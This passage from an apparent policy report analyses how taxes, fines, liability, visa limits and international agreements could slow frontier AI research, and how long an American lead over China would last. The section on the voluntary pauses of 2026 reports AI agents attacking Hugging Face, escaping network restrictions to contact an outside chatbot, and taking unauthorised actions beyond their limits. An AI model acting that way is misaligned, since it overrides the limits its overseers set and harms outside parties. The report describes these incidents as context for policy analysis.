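A 10 percent loss would make a year's progress take almost six weeks longer. A 1 percent loss would add less than four days, and the company could make up for the delay by running slightly more AI.

Both columns leave out chips. If computing power contributes about two-thirds of research effort and labour only a third, as the spending estimate from Ho and Whitfill suggests, losing a tenth of the labour would reduce research effort by about 3.5 percent, even with no AI researchers. But the table counts all researchers equally, and a company whose 100 departing staff included its ten best might lose far more than a tenth of its progress.

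If a fee or a ban makes researchers harder to hire, the company will also hand more of their work to AI wherever AI can do it, which could bring full RSI closer. Visa rules apply to safety researchers too. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues warn that a company with fewer human researchers may have fewer people to check what its AI systems are doing, and that a handful of people could end up controlling AI development.

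### How long companies will need people

Current evidence suggests that companies still need people for most research results, though not for every task. METR found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers, and Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area of the company's research by August. In a mid-2026 test, AI agents worked on the research questions behind two papers. They proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but the authors rated the quality of the agents' work only 2 out of 4 for one paper and 1 out of 4 for the other. Their complaints included unprincipled choices of data and experiments, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. Two papers are a tiny sample, and newer models may do better.

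Routine coding is already closer to the second case, since AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic. A company that lost a tenth of its junior programmers could probably replace much of their work with AI, but losing a tenth of the people who choose the experiments would still hurt. A broad visa fee is poorly suited to this purpose because it discourages companies from hiring the more replaceable staff, but they can easily afford it for the few people they need most.

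This situation might last another year or two if OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, and less if Amodei's expectations are right. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in making progress sound fast. Controls on researchers would probably become gradually less effective before then. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how many researchers there are and how they spend their time, which could give some warning. If a company's research kept speeding up while its human workforce shrank, people would probably no longer be the main constraint.

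MIRI's research ban would also become harder to enforce. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing AI was not obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence. But they warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. Interviewing former researchers would reveal little about work a model had done overnight. Inspectors might learn more from the model's logs, since AI systems can record their work in far more detail than people do, but only if the company kept the logs and shared them.

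A government could also respond to automation by requiring a minimum level of human involvement in research, which Chan and colleagues mention as something policymakers may have to consider. If a qualified person had to understand and approve each major experiment, the supply of such people would limit the pace of research however capable the AI became. A limit on researchers would then still have an effect after AI could do their jobs. But companies would want each approval to be as quick as possible, and inspectors would have to determine whether reviewers had understood the experiments or only signed the forms.

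## How far taxes, fines and liability change what developers do

How much research a company gives up because of a tax, a fine or the threat of a lawsuit depends on how large the charge is compared with what the research is worth to it.

### When to fix the price and when to fix the quantity

Economists usually start with Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If a government knew everything, a tax and a cap would work equally well, because it could work out the right amount of pollution, or of research, and then either forbid more or set the tax at which companies would stop there by themselves. In practice, it doesn't know how much companies would pay to go further.

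Suppose a government expects a tax of $1 per chip-hour to hold a company's research to 100 million chip-hours a year, but research proves more valuable than expected and the company uses 130 million. If each chip-hour does about $1 of harm, the extra hours were worth at least as much to the company as the harm they did. But if serious danger begins at 110 million chip-hours, the tax has let the company pass that point, which a cap of 100 million would have prevented.

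Weitzman expressed this in a formula. Let b be how steeply the harm from each extra hour rises, c how steeply its value to the company falls, and σ² the variance of the government's error about that value. The advantage of a tax over a cap is then roughly:

σ²(c − b) ÷ 2c²

With c at 1 and σ² at 4, the tax is better than the cap by 2 if every hour does the same harm, and worse by 4 if harm rises three times as steeply as value falls. This reasoning underlies Calero's rule that taxes suit harm that rises smoothly and caps suit harm that jumps. Weitzman's extreme example is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights might bring too few or too many, so ordering the right number is better.

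Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula, so not knowing how dangerous AI research is doesn't by itself favour a cap over a tax. But Weitzman adds that a cap gains an advantage if an activity's value and harm tend to rise together. This could easily happen in AI, where a discovery that made experiments more valuable might also bring full RSI closer. A taxed company would then do more research just when it was most dangerous.

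A tax can do better than a quantity limit when harm builds up over many years. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, calculated that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit. One year's emissions add little to what is already in the air, so a mistake in any one year matters little. Knowledge of how to build AI also accumulates, which might favour a tax while progress is slow, but in an intelligence explosion a single year's mistake could be decisive.

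### A tax that rises with the harm

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman compared a cap only with a tax at one fixed rate. The rate of a tax on a harmful activity could rise with the harm, as income tax rates rise with income. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a cap is itself an extreme tax, zero up to the limit and prohibitive above it. A tax schedule that matched the expected harm would do better than a cap, since companies would still use their own knowledge of what the activity was worth. Weitzman had considered such schedules but thought them too complicated to be practical.

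Calero's progressive tax on R&D compute is close to what Kaplow and Shavell propose, although he keeps a cap above it. The tax would start only past a threshold, to spare small companies, and rise more steeply as a company approached the cap. Suppose the government charged nothing on the first $1 billion of R&D compute, 10 percent on the next $4 billion and 50 percent on the next $5 billion, with a cap at $10 billion. A company using $8 billion would pay $1.9 billion, or about 24 percent on average, but would pay 50 percent on any further compute. Growing companies would move into higher brackets, so the tax would lose its effect more slowly than a flat tax.

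Calero would base the tax on operations rather than dollars, which would favour experiments, the part of research that Calero most wants to slow. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that experiments perform fewer operations per chip-hour than final training runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs. An experiment that performed half as many operations per chip-hour as a final training run would be taxed half as much per chip-hour.

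Kaplow and Shavell's ideal schedule is harder to apply to AI than to a single polluting factory. Where several companies cause harm together, the right rate for each depends on what the others do, which nobody knows until afterwards. The government would also have to estimate the expected harm. If another year of frontier research carried a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the tax should be $1 trillion, which would in practice be a ban. If the chance were one in 100,000, the tax should be $1 billion. People who disagree about whether to ban the research would probably disagree just as much about the rate.

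### Why a flat token tax misses internal research

A tax on tokens is simpler. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a percentage charge on what customers pay for a model's output. At 10 percent, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. They want the tax to replace revenue that governments may lose if AI takes over jobs, and to give countries without their own AI companies a share of the proceeds.

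Irwin and colleagues chose a tax on final consumption, partly to avoid discouraging AI development, and would exempt sales between businesses. The tax also wouldn't apply when Claude writes training code for Anthropic, because nothing is sold. Companies that run open models on their own machines could escape it too, which Irwin and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

A token tax could still slow research a little by reducing the revenue that pays for it, as Calero notes. But it could also speed research up. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $500 billion on computing over a decade and must pay for much of that computing even if it goes unused, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. If the tax led customers to buy less, the company could use the idle chips for research at little extra cost.

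Irwin and colleagues think a tax on computing operations would put innovation at greater risk than their own tax. They also object that if a company's model came to need half as many operations to produce the same text, the company would pay half as much tax. That is a defect in a tax meant to raise revenue, but it matters less to a government trying to slow research, which would want to tax computing power regardless of what it was used to produce.

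### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a promising technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them can't switch back to the old one.

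Gradual adoption is best because waiting provides information. In one numerical example, people initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, each year without a disaster lowers that probability, to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

A sector should adopt the technology when its yearly gain exceeds its expected yearly loss from being unable to switch back. In the example, that expected loss starts at 0.5 percent of what the sector would lose in a disaster (a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming × a 5 percent chance that it arrives this year × a 50 percent chance that the sector can't switch back). Sectors with the least to lose should therefore adopt first. Full adoption in the example takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year.

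If a technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay matters less when the eventual benefits are so large. This holds only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth; otherwise, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

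Companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that companies there would otherwise ignore, corrects the problem completely, so Quartz overstated the result when it reported that they found taxes ineffective. A single rate often falls short because it can delay adoption but can't change which sectors go first. For example, disinformation written by AI might be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy, and that company could adopt AI before a hospital did at any common tax rate.

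Acemoglu and Lensman therefore add a "regulatory sandbox". Firms in sectors where the technology could do little harm are free to adopt it, while those in sectors where it could do the most harm must wait until a set date. Combining the sandbox with a tax works better than either alone.

All this concerns the use of a technology, not research into it. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so a tax cannot slow its progress. People in the model also learn about the danger by waiting, whereas under RSI the research itself may bring the danger closer. But the objection to a single tax rate probably applies to research too. A flat tax on R&D compute would lead companies to cut the work they valued least, which might be safety research. A lower rate for safety research would avoid this, provided companies couldn't relabel other work to qualify.

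### How research spending responds to its cost

Governments usually subsidise research rather than tax it, so most of the evidence comes from tax credits. Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen found that in nine rich countries between 1979 and 1997, a 10 percent fall in the cost of research raised the amount of research by about 1 percent at first and by nearly 10 percent in the long run. The long-run elasticity, the percentage change in research when its cost rises by 1 percent, was therefore about −1.

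Other estimates are larger. Nirupama Rao found an elasticity of about −2 for American companies in the 1980s, even in the short run. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found about −4 for smaller British companies, and suggested that they respond strongly because they have trouble raising money. Companies may also overstate how much research they add. A study of a Chinese tax break attributed about a quarter of the reported increase in research to companies relabelling other expenses.

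A US tax change that took effect in 2022 was closer to a tax on research. Companies had to spread their deductions for domestic research, including software development, over five years instead of taking them at once. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025, starting with the 2025 tax year. At a 21 percent tax rate and an 8 percent discount rate, the delay made research about 4.5 percent more expensive, so an elasticity of −1 would predict about 4.5 percent less research. Mary Cowx, Rebecca Lester and Michelle Nessa estimated that the most research-intensive companies cut their research by about $12 billion in the first year.

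No such effect is visible in Anthropic's total operating costs, which rose from about $0.6 billion in 2023 to $3.4 billion in 2024, while the rule applied. The revenue and operating losses in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* imply these figures. Costs might have grown slightly faster without the rule.

### Why frontier developers may respond less

Frontier developers have much less trouble raising money than small British companies do. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, before it sold any shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. That loss is weak evidence that the company could not afford a tax, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge caused by the company's rise in value.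 Anthropic made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. A 10 percent tax on that spending would have been $410 million, about 0.3 percent of the money Anthropic held in June 2026.

Long contracts also limit how much developers can respond to a tax, at least for some years. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that the company has to book much of its computing power years ahead, and cites a New York Times tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion. A new tax on buying computing power would come too late to change those purchases. A tax on using it for research could still persuade the company to use more of its chips to serve customers, but only if that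 paid better than research after tax.

Suppliers might absorb part of a tax on all AI computing. If Nvidia is already selling every chip it can get made, and the tax lowers what buyers will pay, Nvidia may cut its prices and sell the same number. The government would then collect revenue without reducing the supply of chips. Goolsbee found a similar effect in ordinary research, where part of American government funding went to higher salaries for scientists instead of more science.

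Two things could make developers more responsive to taxes. Computing costs took 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so its managers would notice a tax on computing, and its new shareholders may want profits sooner than its early backers did. But a company could respond by moving research abroad, which would reduce its tax bill without slowing its work.

### Five weeks of growth

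Suppose a government puts a 10 percent tax on R&D compute and the elasticity is −1. The company then uses about 10 percent less R&D compute than it would without the tax. For example, a company with a fixed research budget buys roughly a tenth less when everything costs a tenth more.

If R&D compute triples every year, it grows by a tenth in about five weeks, so the taxed company reaches any given level of compute about that much later. The best current growth figures cover spending on all computing, not just research. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier. At Anthropic's growth rate, the tax would delay a company by about four weeks.

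| Elasticity | Cut from a 10% tax | Delay if compute triples yearly | Delay if it grows 3.8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1% | 3 days | 3 days |
| −1 | 10% | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| −2 | 20% | 11 weeks | 9 weeks |

Even these delays may be overestimates, since each dollar buys more computing power every year and compute therefore grows faster than spending. They also measure delays in compute rather than capability. If research speed depends on the square root of R&D compute, a 10 percent cut in that compute slows research by only about 5 percent.

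A larger tax would do more. If the company kept its research budget fixed, a 100 percent tax would halve its R&D compute and delay its growth by seven or eight months at OpenAI's growth rate. But a constant tax of any size delays growth only once, because R&D compute would still triple each year from the lower level.

To hold growth to a doubling each year instead of a tripling, a government would have to keep raising the tax rate. With an elasticity of −1, the rate would need to be 50 percent in the first year, 125 percent in the second and about 240 percent in the third. A progressive schedule like Calero's could make some of these increases automatic, but few people would consider the third-year rate a mild disincentive.

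### Fines of 3 percent of turnover

Unlike a tax, a fine is something a company pays only if it is caught breaking a rule. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Company and year | Turnover | Maximum fine | Reliability of the turnover figure |
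|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $138 million | Audited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $13 billion | About $390 million | Unaudited press reports |
| Alphabet, 2025 | About $400 billion | About $12 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $39 billion | $1.2 billion | Unaudited half-year figures, extended at the second quarter's pace |

The maximum fine based on Anthropic's 2025 turnover would have covered less than three days of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. The fine is also tiny compared with what the company can raise. Google alone has committed up to $40 billion, Daily Sabah reported, and Hindustan Times said before the November listing that the share sale could raise as much as $100 billion. Fines based on the previous year's turnover are especially weak against a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than twice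 its revenue for all of 2025.

American state penalties are smaller still. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every half-hour.

Whether a fine deters also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the EU adopted a waiting period, and a company could gain $1 billion by ignoring it. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. The current maximum, a share of last year's turnover, would be enough for Alphabet but far too little for Anthropic or OpenAI. A fine for each day of unlawful use, set at several times the company's daily spending on computing, would keep up better with the company's growth.

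The Commission can also restrict a model or order its provider to withdraw it from the European market, which could cost the company far more than a fine of 3 percent of its turnover. But the company might still use the model for research in California, the use that a government worried about RSI would most want to stop.

### Liability for harm

Under a negligence rule, like the one Amodei would keep, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was.

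Strict liability gives a company a much stronger reason to slow its research than negligence does. Under negligence, a company that expects courts to find its precautions reasonable can double its research without expecting to pay more. Under strict liability, each additional risky experiment adds to the damages it expects to pay, so it has a reason to run fewer of them and to run them more carefully.

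Lawsuits can cost developers much more than fines. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, a copyright case about pirated books. That was about a third of its revenue for the year and 11 times the maximum EU fine on that revenue. The settlement gave developers a strong reason not to train on pirated books, but there is little sign that it slowed Anthropic's research.

Liability works much less well when the harm would exceed what the company owns. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the average harm is $10 billion. Anthropic had total assets of $147 billion in June, so even if the damage cost it everything it owned, its average payment would be $147 million, or 1.5 percent of the average harm. Its shareholders could lose more, because the company is worth far more than its assets. At a value of $1.5 trillion, the low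 end of what Hindustan Times reported before the listing, their average loss would be $1.5 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removed the danger would therefore not be worth it to shareholders, even though it would prevent an average of $10 billion in harm.

In the worst cases there might be no court left to award damages. The people who run these companies would also be among the victims, and that prospect may well influence them more than any lawsuit could.

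Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts charge companies for catastrophic risks after smaller accidents, when the companies can still pay. Suppose a practice has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing that $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million, and a one-in-100 chance of causing a minor accident that costs $50 million. If courts added $10 billion in punitive damages after each minor accident, the company would expect to pay an extra $100 million, equal to the expected loss from the disaster. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might qualify for such damages if a court accepted that similar conduct could have led to something far worse.

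American courts would probably not allow this without a change in the law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages are constitutional. The award in this example would be 200 times the ordinary damages. A judge would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened.

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay before any accident. Insurers would charge riskier developers more, and might demand inspections that a government had tried and failed to require by law. But insurers can also run out of money. For American nuclear plants, a 1957 law combines private insurance with contributions from the whole industry. It currently provides about $16 billion per accident and limits the industry's liability to that amount. This has made nuclear power insurable, but victims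 or Congress would have to bear any losses above the limit.

Ro Khanna's planned bill would require developers to have insurance before they release a model, Stan reported, so a model used only to help build its successor would apparently not need it. Congress could also require insurance before internal use, but if no insurer would offer it, the requirement would amount to a ban.

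## Whether rivals and later catch-up cancel the delay

A law that slows American developers could gain very little time. Companies it doesn't cover, most of them in China, may develop the dangerous abilities first. Or the developers that slowed down may catch up once the restriction ends, because chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime. A policy can prevent one of these problems without preventing the other.

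### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of the first problem. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

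Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, its only rival has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. The leader will take precautions of only 0.2, because if it took 0.3, the rival could win by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.1, and would prefer that to losing. With the leader's precautions at 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. In general, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so with an enmity of 0.5 they would rise to 0.4.

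Armstrong and his co-authors don't consider a law that slows one team, but their analysis can easily include one if we treat the slowdown as a precaution.

| Rule | Winner | Winner's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| Leader must take at least 0.5 | Rival | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |
| Both must take at least 0.5 | Leader | Just under 0.7 | About 30% |

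A law that binds only the leader makes the rival win the race, as critics of unilateral regulation expect. But the chance of disaster still falls a little, because the rival no longer has to hurry so much. This depends on the rival fearing a disaster as much as the leader does. A rival that didn't believe in the danger might take no precautions, and in this model disaster would then be certain. A law that binds both reduces the chance of disaster far more, since the leader can add its lead of 0.2 to the required 0.5.

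More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, and surprisingly, more information usually does too. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, it averages 67 percent, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. This is an argument for reporting research speeds to governments in confidence, as Chan and colleagues recommend, rather than publishing each company's figures.

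The model has one winner, no second round, and a rival that learns nothing from the leader. The last assumption describes Chinese AI poorly.

### How long the American lead would last

The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Amodei puts the lag at 6 to 12 months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of four months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that export controls and an American crackdown on copying could widen the Chinese lag to nine months.

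Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap by performance. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. That can be true even if Chinese models are half a year behind, because the difference between two models' scores shrinks as both approach the top of a test.

Estimates based on release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic had its Mythos model in February but held it back until June, so a Chinese model that matched it in October would look four months behind when it was actually eight months behind. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, adds two months to Epoch AI's average of about seven months.

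The table shows how long each lag would last if American companies slowed down while Chinese ones advanced at the earlier American pace.

| Estimate | Lag, and longest full stop | At half speed | At 10% below full speed | Number of 60-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, open-weight models | 4 months | 8 months | 3.3 years | 2 |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | 13 months | 5.4 years | 3 |
| ChinaTalk, with unreleased models | 9 months | 18 months | 7.5 years | 4 |
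| Top of Amodei's range | 12 months | 24 months | 10 years | 6 |

The longer figures aren't forecasts, since the pace of AI won't stay constant for a decade. But a mild slowdown uses up a lead much more slowly than a pause does. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argued that with China only six to nine months behind, "every month counts". That is a strong objection to a year-long American pause but a much weaker one to a 10 percent slowdown. Repeated waits fall between the two. If each 60-day wait delayed a new generation by its full length, a lead of six and a half months would cover three waits.

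### Rivals that follow the leader

The table assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace without new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead, or 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also save money by waiting a few months to buy training data and practice environments that American companies bought at full price.

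A slowdown among the leading companies would therefore slow their followers too. If American companies kept finished models to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, and ChinaTalk's article suggests that the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shorten the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, and if each adds about three months to the lead, halving American computing power would shorten it by about three months.

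These estimates rest on little evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments with distillation, and the situation is changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would do less to slow China. Coding, the skill that matters most for RSI, is hard to protect because customers can see what the model does even when the company hides the model's reasoning.

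This exposes a gap in Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would restrict how a developer uses its new model in research but still let it sell the model. A Chinese company that got access through a reseller could use the model to improve its own AI before the American developer was allowed to do the same. Congress could close the gap by delaying general release for the same 60 days.

Even a larger lead might not persuade Washington to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks many of them overrate Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips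 to turn it into computing power. Some people would also use RSI to extend the lead, which has the same drawback as in Fist and Khan's plan.

### Whether a lead is worth protecting

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries should not give up regulation to stay ahead in AI. He says doing so makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows development substantially, and being first makes a country safer, and he disputes all three assumptions.

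As evidence for the first point, Abiri notes that the best American model's advantage on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers, fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On a mathematics test, it fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in about a year. Developers publish their methods, researchers change employers, and the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. Abiri concludes that a country that drops its safeguards accepts lasting risks in return for an advantage measured in months.

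He is right that no single model stays ahead for long, but American companies have kept a lead of roughly half a year by continuing to release better ones. His evidence could also support the other side, since a country with a short lead loses it quickly if it stops improving its models.

An intelligence explosion would be the hardest case for Abiri's argument. In the earlier example, where each generation took 0.7 times as long as the one before, a rival 180 days behind starts with half the leader's capability. By day 584, the leader has doubled its capability ten times and the rival four times, so the leader is 128 times as capable as the rival. A six-month lead could then be decisive, unless the rival copied or stole the leader's work.

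Abiri's best answer is that building the system first is worth little if the winner can't control it. Rivals could steal the model, and a misaligned system would threaten the country that made it as well as others. The value of a six-month lead, like the value of a short delay, therefore depends on whether a careful developer could make the system safe in that time.

### Overhang and critical windows

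Even a country with no rivals could lose the time it gained. Preparation is most useful during what Calero calls a "critical window", when AI is close enough to a dangerous ability for researchers to study the danger but does not yet have that ability.

Suppose the window opens in 24 months and lasts 12. A six-month pause today moves it to months 30 to 42, but it still lasts 12 months. A slowdown to half speed during the window would make it last 24 months.

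The pause may even shorten the window because of overhang, the progress that builds up unused during a slowdown. A ban on large training runs does not stop engineers from designing better chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. At the yearly rates given in earlier sections, algorithms become three times as efficient and computing capacity grows 3.3-fold, so six months of progress would roughly triple the effective computing power of a company's next run. The company could then take a larger step after the pause than it would have without one. If progress were still 25 percent faster than usual when the window opened, the window would shrink from 12 months to less than 10.

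How much this matters depends on timing. If the window is far off, the company has time to use up the overhang first, so the pause doesn't change the window's length. Progress in algorithms might also slow during the pause, because some methods work only at large scale. Calero's example is reasoning, which would not have worked well in a model as small as GPT-2.

An early pause could still give the government time to prepare, a benefit that Calero's argument mostly leaves out. Congress might need a year to pass a law, and an agency needs time to hire inspectors, however capable the models are. Six more months before the window opens would help with both, even if they did little for alignment research.

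His argument better supports a rule that stays in force. A 60-day wait for every new frontier model would apply inside the window as well as before it, without anyone having to predict when the window opens. However, the rule would have to last until people had dealt with the danger. More time inside the window also carries risks, since thieves have longer to steal a model and other developers have longer to catch up.

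A slowdown that lasted for years could reduce the overhang. Chipmakers improve partly by producing in large volumes, so chips would probably improve more slowly if a five-year cap on research compute reduced demand. Calero is unsure how strong this effect would be. Developers already want more chips than they can get, so a cap might shorten the queue for chips without reducing production. If AI progress approached natural limits in the meantime, the government could lift the cap without a sudden jump.

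### The voluntary pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, while their competitors kept releasing models.

| Period | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Releases by competitors around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Grok 4.6 from xAI, 12 August |
| Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2 September |
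| From late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 22 September; Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced 30 September |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Four Google Gemini 4 models, mid-October to 18 November |

OpenAI's August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Press Trust of India, the September halt came after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

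Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents that it reported in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the company's later delay, which is at least six weeks, and that Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights and improve alignment before it began pretraining. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

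Six weeks is a large part of a lead over another American company, which may be only a few months, and about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead over China. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or the new one. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so customers would hardly have noticed the delay.

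The pauses show that companies will accept some delay even when a competitor might benefit. Anthropic's long hold on Mythos is perhaps the best example. Amodei said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of it.

These events don't show how much slowing down delays AI. Google had trained the Gemini 4 models before Anthropic's delay could have affected the competition, and the effect of postponing a training run in November might not appear in finished products until well into 2027. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses came close together, so neither company is a good comparison for the other. Both companies stopped only some of their work and could move staff and chips to the rest.

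The companies also chose when to pause. OpenAI paused when its agents were misbehaving, and might have had to spend some of that time fixing them anyway. Other things were also speeding up research at the time. METR measured faster progress at Anthropic over a period that included the summer pause, but nobody knows how fast the company would have moved without the pause. To estimate the effect of pausing, researchers would need to know the planned and actual dates of training runs at several companies, and how those companies used their staff and computing power in between.

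### What the United States and China have agreed

A joint slowdown would avoid much of the problem with rivals. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The governments didn't even use the same name for the dialogue, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

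In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but neither limits AI research. If a swarm of agents from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the hotline to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. It would also give each side a contact if they later wanted to negotiate limits. In October, El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported that neither government seemed ready to slow down.

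Anthropic suggested in June that an agreement could loosely follow the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Anthropic's two conditions, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, are that the leading developers take part and that they have a credible way to show they have slowed down. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise considers American and Chinese participation essential.

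The missile comparison is not very close. Under the 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the other side destroy its missiles and monitor a factory gate for new ones. An inspector who watches a company delete a model can't be sure that no copy remains. A slowdown agreement would therefore have to concentrate on what companies do with their chips, and inspectors would need to establish several things:

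- Neither country has large clusters that it did not declare.
- Training runs and total research computing stay within the agreed limits.
- Companies observe any waiting period before a new model works on its successor.

Monitoring chips and checking logs could help with the first two, but the third requires access to a company's internal work. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, but each government would have to either trust the other's evaluators or admit foreign ones, who might learn commercial and military secrets.

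The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as an equal restriction. If both halved their research computing, American companies would keep their 16-fold advantage, which China might refuse to make permanent. If both accepted the same ceiling, the United States would give up far more computing and might lose most of its lead.

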